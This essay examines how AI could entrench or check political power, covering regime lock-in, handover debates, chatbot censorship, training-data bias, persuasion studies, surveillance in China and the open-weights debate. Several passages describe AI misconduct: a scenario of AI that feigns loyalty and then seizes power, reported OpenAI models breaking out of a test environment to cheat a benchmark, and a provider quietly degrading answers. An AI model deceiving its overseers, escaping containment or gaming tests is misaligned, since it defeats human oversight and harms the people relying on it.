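Hadshar doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote. She told Qureshi that parties might instead use biased AI systems to choose candidates who suited the technology companies. The candidates would compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters would be content because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Kuwait's merchants accepted a similar arrangement once their rulers had oil.

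Boix's most interesting remedy is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake at birth. Owners could spend the returns as adults but could not sell the stake. A tax on robots could pay for it. People would then have an income that didn't depend on wages or each year's budget, but they would still need courts willing to enforce their ownership.

### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

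Past dictatorships faced succession problems, disloyalty and foreign rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that these were among the main reasons totalitarian rule didn't last. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed much of the system, partly because they didn't share its founders' convictions.

AI might solve the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI systems could keep a detailed record of a ruler's goals or a state's constitution and follow it long after the founders had died. Computers can store many copies and compare them to correct errors, so the goals need not drift from one generation to the next. AI staff would not grow old, and if their training had worked, they would not form ambitions of their own.

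To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of ending at about 0.07%:

(1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

That is about a fifth of the average risk for the empires Ciliberti studied, and less than a hundredth of the risk implied by the eight-year median duration of personalist dictatorships since 1945. AI would therefore have to make one-man rule far safer.

A ruler with loyal AI staff could still be conquered. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that other countries defeated Nazi Germany in war, and that the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were run differently. A government that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory and resources, although Hadshar says it isn't clear this will be technically possible.

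Lock-in also requires the ruler to know that his AI systems share his goals. Developers can't yet guarantee that they do, as Anthropic's warning about Claude illustrates. Forethought considers a case in which a leader takes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal and then takes power from him. Egypt's sultans made a similar mistake with the mamluks. Such a takeover would end the dictator's rule without returning power to the public.

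The case for lock-in is therefore a chain of forecasts, though a plausible enough one to make the fall of past tyrannies less reassuring.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up control willingly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The argument for a handover is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, more people will die if humans insist on keeping control.

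Mills cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios report had confused governing a society with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*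 that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios stood by its report.

Some critics didn't accept the denial. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover, though this estimate is one person's impression rather than a survey result.

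People can expect a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who thought rule by a benevolent AI was the only remaining option but said it wasn't his preferred outcome. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, made the same distinction in a Harvard lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share the view that AI will sideline humans because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, some of the employees in the Axios report may have been predicting a handover rather than recommending it.

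Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but much of government consists of tasks that officials carry out, such as choosing whom to audit or arrest. In February 2026, Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Such a weapon completes a task from beginning to end and replaces a soldier who could have refused to fire.

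## AI as a source of public information and a means of control

More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them ask it questions. A chatbot can explain a tax bill, a court ruling or a diagnosis to anyone who asks, which could help the public hold governments to account. But whoever controls a chatbot can shape millions of answers at once, and governments can use AI to watch and censor the people asking.

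### Hall's comparison with print

The political economist Andrew Hall argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that AI continues what the printing press began. He starts with Condorcet, who traced the Enlightenment to cheap books. But readers still had to find the right book, understand it and work out what it meant for them. AI can do much of this for people, so Hall expects it to change politics more than print did.

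Hall cites a study of American newspapers by James Snyder and David Strömberg. It found that where the press covered representatives more closely, voters knew more about them and the representatives worked harder. An assistant that can answer any question might have a larger effect. Hall also imagines AI delegates that follow council meetings on a voter's behalf and apply for benefits the voter has overlooked.

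Hall accepts that the comparison with print is imperfect. Many towns had presses, and nobody could alter a book after selling it, whereas a few companies run the leading AI models and can change them remotely. An AI delegate might not pursue a complaint against the company that runs it. Models also choose sources badly. Hall's group found that models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to the party's website but to very little from established newspapers.

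Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, is more pessimistic. He argues in the Nepali Times that the early internet dispersed power, but that governments and large companies then gathered the data. He thinks AI could make closed political systems more stable than open ones.

Neither essay tests whether people learn from chatbots, but Lennart Luettgau and colleagues did in 2025, in randomised experiments with 2,858 people in Britain. People who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about as much as people who searched the internet. The result is reassuring about chatbots' accuracy but supports Hall only modestly, because people who could already use a search engine gained nothing extra. Britain also has a free press for chatbots to draw on, so the result may not hold in countries without one.

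### Where control enters a chatbot's answers

A developer trains a model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to answer questions in ways the developer approves of. When someone uses the chatbot, the company can add hidden instructions, and a separate filter can block or replace the answer. Many chatbots also search the web, so their answers depend partly on the sources they use.

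Hidden instructions are the quickest of these to change. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. An instruction to leave one scandal out of news summaries would be much harder to spot.

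Governments can influence AI models through training data, even when they don't regulate the companies that build them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of a public collection of training text for passages from news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites wouldn't remove most of them.

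The researchers then gave an open-weight model, Llama 2, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, the same questions in Chinese and in English. Research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and 75% of the time they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more likely commercial models were to favour its government when asked in that country's language.

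The Llama experiment is the best evidence that state media affects models, because the researchers controlled the training data. The size of the effect on commercial models is less certain, because their training data is secret and because further training on a set of articles may have more effect than including the same articles in the original training data. The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues report that three of their six studies gave the same results with newer models.

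State media has an advantage in AI training data because it is usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. The problem is worst in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text available for training.

Letting AI systems search the web doesn't remove the bias. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when users asked questions in the national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations for those questions, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. In India, the newspapers that made state governments more responsive to disasters were those in regional languages, so AI may be least independent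 in the languages where independent news could help most.

### What Chinese models leave out

Some people expect chatbots to undermine dictatorships because chatbots are hard to censor. *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* cites a *Wall Street Journal* editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". China's government has tried to prevent this since 2023, when it required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release.

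In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

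DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Users can at least infer from a refusal, but not from a false answer, that there may be something to look up elsewhere.

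Chinese models may refuse questions partly because decades of censorship have removed a lot of information from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu tested this by asking in English as well. Most models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results suggest, but don't prove, that the companies are following the government's rules. The comparison over time is weaker evidence. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the rules, refused least, but it also came out of a university, which could explain the difference.

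Counting only refusals understates how much Chinese models restrict political information, because they also evade questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models evaded 23% of political questions in Chinese, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones.

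Political control of AI also affects medical information. When researchers asked DeepSeek about the Chinese government's past failures in public health, it replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements", according to *DeepSeek for healthcare*. Such an answer could be dangerous in an epidemic.

American models aren't neutral either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* shows that models' ratings of political figures vary with the developer's region and the language of the question. But people in an open country can compare an American model with a Chinese or a French one. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so people there need a VPN or a downloaded model to make the same comparison.

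### How well AI changes people's minds

A chatbot can also try to persuade its users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation.

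The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points. With GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinions 41% more than a written message by the same model, and 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

Giving AI personal information about the people it was talking to made it only 0.4 points more persuasive, though many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. How developers trained a model afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

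The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive.

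AI can now beat skilled human persuaders too. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

These results don't necessarily favour the powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so large companies aren't the only ones that can use the technique. The main advantage of a large company with a popular assistant is that millions of users already come to it for help, whereas a campaign with a persuasive model still has to find people willing to talk to it.

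Participants in the experiments were also paid, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about transport policy. In a democracy, people would probably hear from the other side as well. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

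### One assistant and many newspapers

Suppose a country has five newspapers, and each has a 20% chance of ignoring a government scandal. If they decide independently, the chance that all five ignore it is:

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If everyone relies on one AI assistant with the same 20% chance of leaving the scandal out, there is a 20% chance that nobody hears about it. Fujimori's intelligence chief needed to bribe every television channel in Peru, and controlling a single assistant would have cost him much less.

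The real situation is between these cases. Several companies offer assistants, but they train their models on much of the same web text, so one model's omissions are likely to appear in others.

A newspaper also prints the same story for all its readers, which lets rivals and critics dispute it. A chatbot's answers are private and vary with the wording and language of the question. Pan and Xu detected a pattern by asking each question 100 times, but an ordinary user sees one answer and doesn't know what other people were told. Even an accurate answer may do little to encourage protest, since nobody can be sure that others have read it.

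A chatbot is in some ways better than a newspaper, because a reader can ask it to explain a difficult paragraph or make the case against an editorial. But someone still has to uncover scandals, and there will be fewer reporters to do that if people get their news from AI summaries and stop paying for newspapers. Partly for this reason, Hall wants new ways for AI companies to pay news organisations.

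### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps governments control people predates the current generation of chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of what local governments bought. Local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

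It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protests, because places that expect unrest buy more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside the control of the police. They tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more AI.

It did. With an average amount of AI, a one-unit increase in their measure of favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 units. In places one standard deviation above the average, the effect was about a quarter smaller:

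0.918 − 0.227 ≈ 0.69

Where the authorities had also bought many cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because places with more AI were richer or better run. But unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so some other change in policing could still explain part of the result.

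Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is an early, limited case of AI replacing people who might refuse an order. Within two years of a first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, many of them for commercial customers. Government spending on repression therefore helped to pay for better AI. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

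Later events show the limits of the technology. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to search for. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, partly because of the protests and partly because of the economic cost, and the police later detained some of the protesters. Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who didn't cover their hair, but many continued to defy the rule. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, not technology.

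They also argue that AI will always struggle to find unknown opponents, because there are so few of them. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats:

Real threats found: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,000 of the people the system flags is a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That may be true, but a dictator doesn't need a perfect one. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would cut the false alarms to about 100, and some dictators would be willing to arrest 100 innocent people. AI could do much of the checking by reading the messages of everyone flagged.

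Censorship has also become more automatic. In September 2025, a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A user of the Chinese app WeChat joked about it in a private message to a colleague, who never received it. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes this case and adds that people still make the final decision on ambiguous posts. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, similarly emphasises how much China still relies on neighbourhood committees and local police.

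### Whether AI tells rulers the truth

In 2018 Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI might keep a feared ruler informed, because a government could collect data on everyone and analyse it centrally. Twentieth-century dictatorships were bad at using the information they gathered, but AI might turn that weakness into an advantage.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reply in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI is more likely to repeat a regime's own mistakes. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more. A program that learns from those arrests sends 60% of patrols to the first district, where police again make 60% of the arrests. The prediction looks correct, so the government becomes more confident in its false belief that the first district has more dissidents. The same thing can happen in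 a democracy, but people there can complain publicly, and newspapers and courts may take up the complaint.

Farrell later called the article's statements "plausibility claims". Farrell (2023), *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, credits the political scientist Eddie Yang with a proper test of a similar argument. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real program that a Chinese company used to identify sensitive posts. Because frightened people hide their opinions, the program has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Yang reports that its accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the government needs it most.

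More posts from China barely improved the program, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could speak more freely, improved it considerably. Free speech abroad can therefore help a dictator's censors, although people on Twitter don't always use the coded language that people use inside China.

Yang's experiment measured how well AI censors, which differs somewhat from how well it informs a ruler. It also used an older kind of AI. Today's language models were trained on far more text and can probably recognize many puns and hints that Yang's program missed. But they can't detect opinions people have never expressed, and frightened citizens may not be honest with a government chatbot either.

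AI should help more with facts that can be learned without relying on anyone's honesty. A government with satellite images could have estimated China's 1959 harvest without asking village leaders. China's leaders hope that cameras will let them see local problems without relying on officials' reports.

Officials can still interfere with such systems. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting new diseases. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials didn't use it properly, and the authorities there punished a doctor who warned his colleagues. Better software wouldn't have removed their reasons for hiding the outbreak.

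Censored chatbots could add to the problem. An official who asks one about past failures may get the same evasive answer as everybody else. The leadership could keep an uncensored model for itself, but it would have to decide which officials to trust with it.

### Stronger evidence for control

So far, the evidence that AI helps rulers control people is stronger than the evidence that it helps people control rulers. Beraja and colleagues linked AI to less unrest in real cities, and the tests of Chinese models show political control in services people already use. The British experiments measured what people knew, not whether anyone held a politician to account as a result. Hall may still be right, particularly in countries with elections and competing AI companies, where voters can act on what they learn.

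The evidence that AI keeps rulers informed is much weaker than the evidence that it helps them prevent protests. This makes its success against protest more worrying, because protests are one of the few ways a dictator finds out that a policy is failing. If AI stops protests early but can't identify the complaints behind them, the ruler becomes safer but learns less, and the policy may continue for longer.

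## Whether open AI models are like the printing press

If a company or government can change what a chatbot tells people, one remedy is to give people the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can question it in private, retrain it to discuss subjects its developer avoided, and keep using it after the developer changes its plans. *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025), an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, compares this with printing. The press broke the medieval Church's near-monopoly on publishing and interpreting texts, and AI might spread skills that only a small elite now has, such as programming.

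Stanley starts from George Orwell's remark that tanks favour despots because they are complicated and expensive, while muskets are "inherently democratic". In 2022, chatbots looked like tanks. By 2025, Stanley had some hope that they would end up more like muskets, but that would depend on how many groups could train good models and whether people could run them on their own machines.

### Copying and recalling

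Open models are most like printed books in how hard they are to recall. The authorities who hunted Michael Servetus's book destroyed all but three of about 1,000 copies. A downloaded model is harder to get rid of, because anyone who has it can make more perfect copies in hours. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, consists of nearly three trillion numbers (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At one byte per number, that is about three terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Dario Amodei, writing on Anthropic's website in July 2026, considers it a danger that nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them.

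Unlike a printed book, which costs money to copy but nothing to read, a model costs almost nothing to copy but needs computing power every time it runs. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs a set of specialised chips that few people own. However, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year or less. So people can keep a good model at home if they accept one that is some months behind the best.

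### Who can make an original

In the sixteenth century anyone who could write could produce a pamphlet, and a printer could equip a shop for several years' wages. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Howard expected volunteers to get around this cost by pooling their computers, as people had for scientific projects such as Folding@home, but companies with large computing budgets trained the leading open models of 2026.

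People can still change a model that someone else has paid for. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks counts over 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Most adapt a model to a particular task and don't give their makers the means to train its successor.

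The public therefore depends on a few companies to keep releasing models, and those companies may stop. Brooks notes that Meta, which had long championed open models, delayed its largest one in 2025 and suggested it might keep its most advanced future models closed. Part of the problem is that open models earn little. Tech Policy Press cites a Mozilla report that they do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. Luther's pamphlets sold well, so his printers did not have this problem.

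A halt to new releases would also do more damage to open models than it would have done to print. People in 1550 could still follow the argument of a pamphlet from 1520, but a model from 2023 can't do most of the work that people now give to AI. Everyone would keep the models they had already downloaded, but within a few years those would be of little use against someone with a current model.

### The same weights and a thousand times the work

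Unlike a printed book, an AI model can perform work as well as convey knowledge. For example, it can carry out surveillance as well as describe it. How much work it does depends on how many copies its owner can run at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper and a security ministry download the same open AI model. The newspaper can afford to run 10 copies and the ministry 10,000. Each copy can check 100,000 documents or messages a day. The country's people send a billion messages a day.

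| Task | Newspaper | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one clause of a new law | Seconds | Seconds |
| Check a leak of 500,000 documents | Half a day | Under a minute |
| Check one day's messages | Almost three years | One day |

For the first two tasks the ministry's advantage hardly matters. The newspaper understands the law just as well and gets through the leak before its next edition. For the third, the ministry can keep up with the whole population and the newspaper can't even begin. (The newspaper also has no access to the messages, which no AI model would change.)

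Real prices give a similar picture. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 for its newest model to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a message averages 100 tokens, reading a billion of them would cost:

1,000,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000 × $2 = $200,000 a day

That is $73 million a year, which many interior ministries could find and very few newspapers could.

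Open weights therefore make people more equal at jobs that need one good answer or a modest amount of work, such as investigating a minister or finding one way into a hospital's computers. They equalize people much less at jobs that need a large volume of work, such as policing a country or running its tax office, and much of a government's power depends on this work.

In a 2026 column for GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that optimists and pessimists about AI and democracy are asking different questions. He thinks they can both be right, because the optimists ask who gets to use AI and the pessimists ask who controls it. He compares AI to hydroelectric power, where a few owners run a dam's turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. Anyone can use a frontier model for $20 a month, but about six companies own the weights and the data centres. Etzioni adds that the printing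 press, which broke the Catholic Church's monopoly on scripture, was also used to build William Randolph Hearst's newspaper empire four centuries later.

Open weights fall between his two categories. A developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded its model the way a power company can cut off a subscriber. But that person still needs chips to run the model and has no say in what the next one will be like.

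Openness can also help rulers. A police force that could never have trained a frontier model can download one, and no company can then cut off its access. The police can also train away any refusal to help with repression, so the safeguard that Anthropic tried to build into Claude would not survive in an open model if its owner wanted to remove it. Richelieu used the press for his *Gazette* because it was available to him, as it had been to Luther.

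### The case for open weights

Howard's practical argument is that most people are not criminals, so if everyone has powerful AI, far more of it will be used for defence than for attack. He points to Linux and Wikipedia, which sceptics thought crazy at first. He would regulate how people use AI, through liability and strict checks on medical and other risky systems, but not the development of models. He thinks developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

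A case from July 2026 makes that last step doubtful. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The harm came during testing, before anyone had used the models in a way that Howard's rules would have covered. But the case also supports Howard, because keeping the weights private didn't prevent the break-in.

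Brooks emphasizes dependence more. If capable AI becomes necessary for ordinary work and only a few companies offer it, everybody else will rent it on those companies' terms, an arrangement he calls "digital feudalism". With an open model, a hospital can look for hidden faults before relying on it and keep patients' records on its own machines. Customers of a closed provider have to trust any promise it makes about privacy.

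Such a provider can make its product worse while people are using it, whereas a printer could refuse to publish a book but could not worsen the copies readers already had. Konwinski gives the example of a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, under which it could quietly degrade a product's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

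Brooks accepts that open models carry more risk than equivalent closed ones. He argues that governments don't restrict electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm, so they should permit open models by default and restrict one only when the evidence is good and no less burdensome measure would work. In August 2025 he could reasonably write that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is no longer true for computer attacks.

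The industry mostly agrees with Brooks. By August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that defenders need models as good as attackers', but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Many signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, sell the chips or computing power people use to run them.

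### The case for restriction

Howard wrote his essay in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which identified three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model. Models also spread quickly because running one costs far less than making one, which means many more people can misuse a frontier model than could build it.

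Their examples still show how fast AI can spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Weeks later, Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to train LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT, for less than $600.

The proposal was milder than Howard's reply suggests. Anderljung and colleagues called open release "an important public good" and listed licensing as one option among several. They compared frontier models with newly discovered security flaws, which researchers keep secret until the software's maker has had time to fix them. They argued that developers should likewise hold back dangerous models until they can show that release is safe.

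Howard objected that an open model can never meet that condition, because whoever has it can always retrain it. This is a good objection to a rule that requires guarantees, but a weaker one to a rule based on whether a release makes serious harm noticeably easier, which a developer can test.

Amodei's position in 2026 is close to that second rule. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that wide access favours defenders in every field. A capable model might help someone quickly turn easily available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. If he is right about biology, Howard's well-meaning majority can't respond fast enough to help much.

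Amodei's greater fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than anyone else's, and he says open weights are irrelevant to it. The most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security ministry. That possibility also limits the argument for openness, because publishing some models doesn't stop a government or company from keeping others secret.

Amodei's critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the charge that safety rules would amount to regulatory capture by protecting the largest companies from cheaper competitors. OpenAI later signed the industry letter. The motive is real, but it has no bearing on whether viruses are easier to make than vaccines.

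The blogger Scott Alexander has similar worries but would not ban open models yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that they probably won't last, because criminals will use them and governments will react. He would wait for that to happen because he expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will probably come first and prompt a ban. He thinks open models might prove safe in the meantime, and that they could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

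Alexander admits that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes in time. He doesn't discuss the further difficulty that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but not recall the model that made the attack possible. Every other group with a copy could still use it.

### What open models do for attackers and defenders

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models improve security because they let more organisations inspect and protect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The argument is plausible, though Moonshot itself publishes such models.

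But publishing a software fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI tested this in October with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before users receive the updated browser. The model used those fixes to produce working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-source software has long relied on publishing code so that more people can find and fix mistakes. Publishing code still helps with this, but the time between publishing a fix and installing it has become more dangerous.

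Moonshot tried to make its own release safer. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, while keeping general programming. This differs from teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals finds less underneath. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
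| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

A model that can write complicated software apparently also learns a lot about breaking it. AsiaOne reports that the company aimed not to release a model better at hacking than any existing one. The release was responsible by that standard, since closed models were ahead and DeepSeek's open model already scored higher. But if every developer only has to avoid surpassing the best existing model, the abilities available to criminals will keep rising.

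### How far behind open models are

When Howard wrote in July 2023, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones and worse than GPT-4. He said, correctly, that they were improving rapidly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open model and the release of that open model's weights.

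| Open model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but by then it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures show open models further behind. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. All of these estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

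Open models could also stay three months behind the frontier and still fall further short of it in ability if progress speeds up. If ability at some task doubles every year, a model three months behind is 84% as good as the leader (0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.84). If it doubles every three months, a model with the same lag is only half as good.

Howard's other expectations were less accurate. He thought outsiders would obtain full models by bribery, blackmail or theft. Amodei describes an easier method called distillation, in which a company trains its own model on many answers from a better one. The Stanford experiment was a small early example. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese companies get within a few months of American ones, though not past them. It needs only the narrow service that Howard thought would shut outsiders out. Having an account without the weights has therefore been less of a handicap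 than he feared, at least for catching up.

He also wrote that "we have time", citing two forecasters who gave AI that could transform the economy a less than 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate looks much too low after the progress of the past three years. It was also an odd forecast for him to rely on, because his main argument applies only if AI becomes extremely powerful.

### Governments decide who gets access

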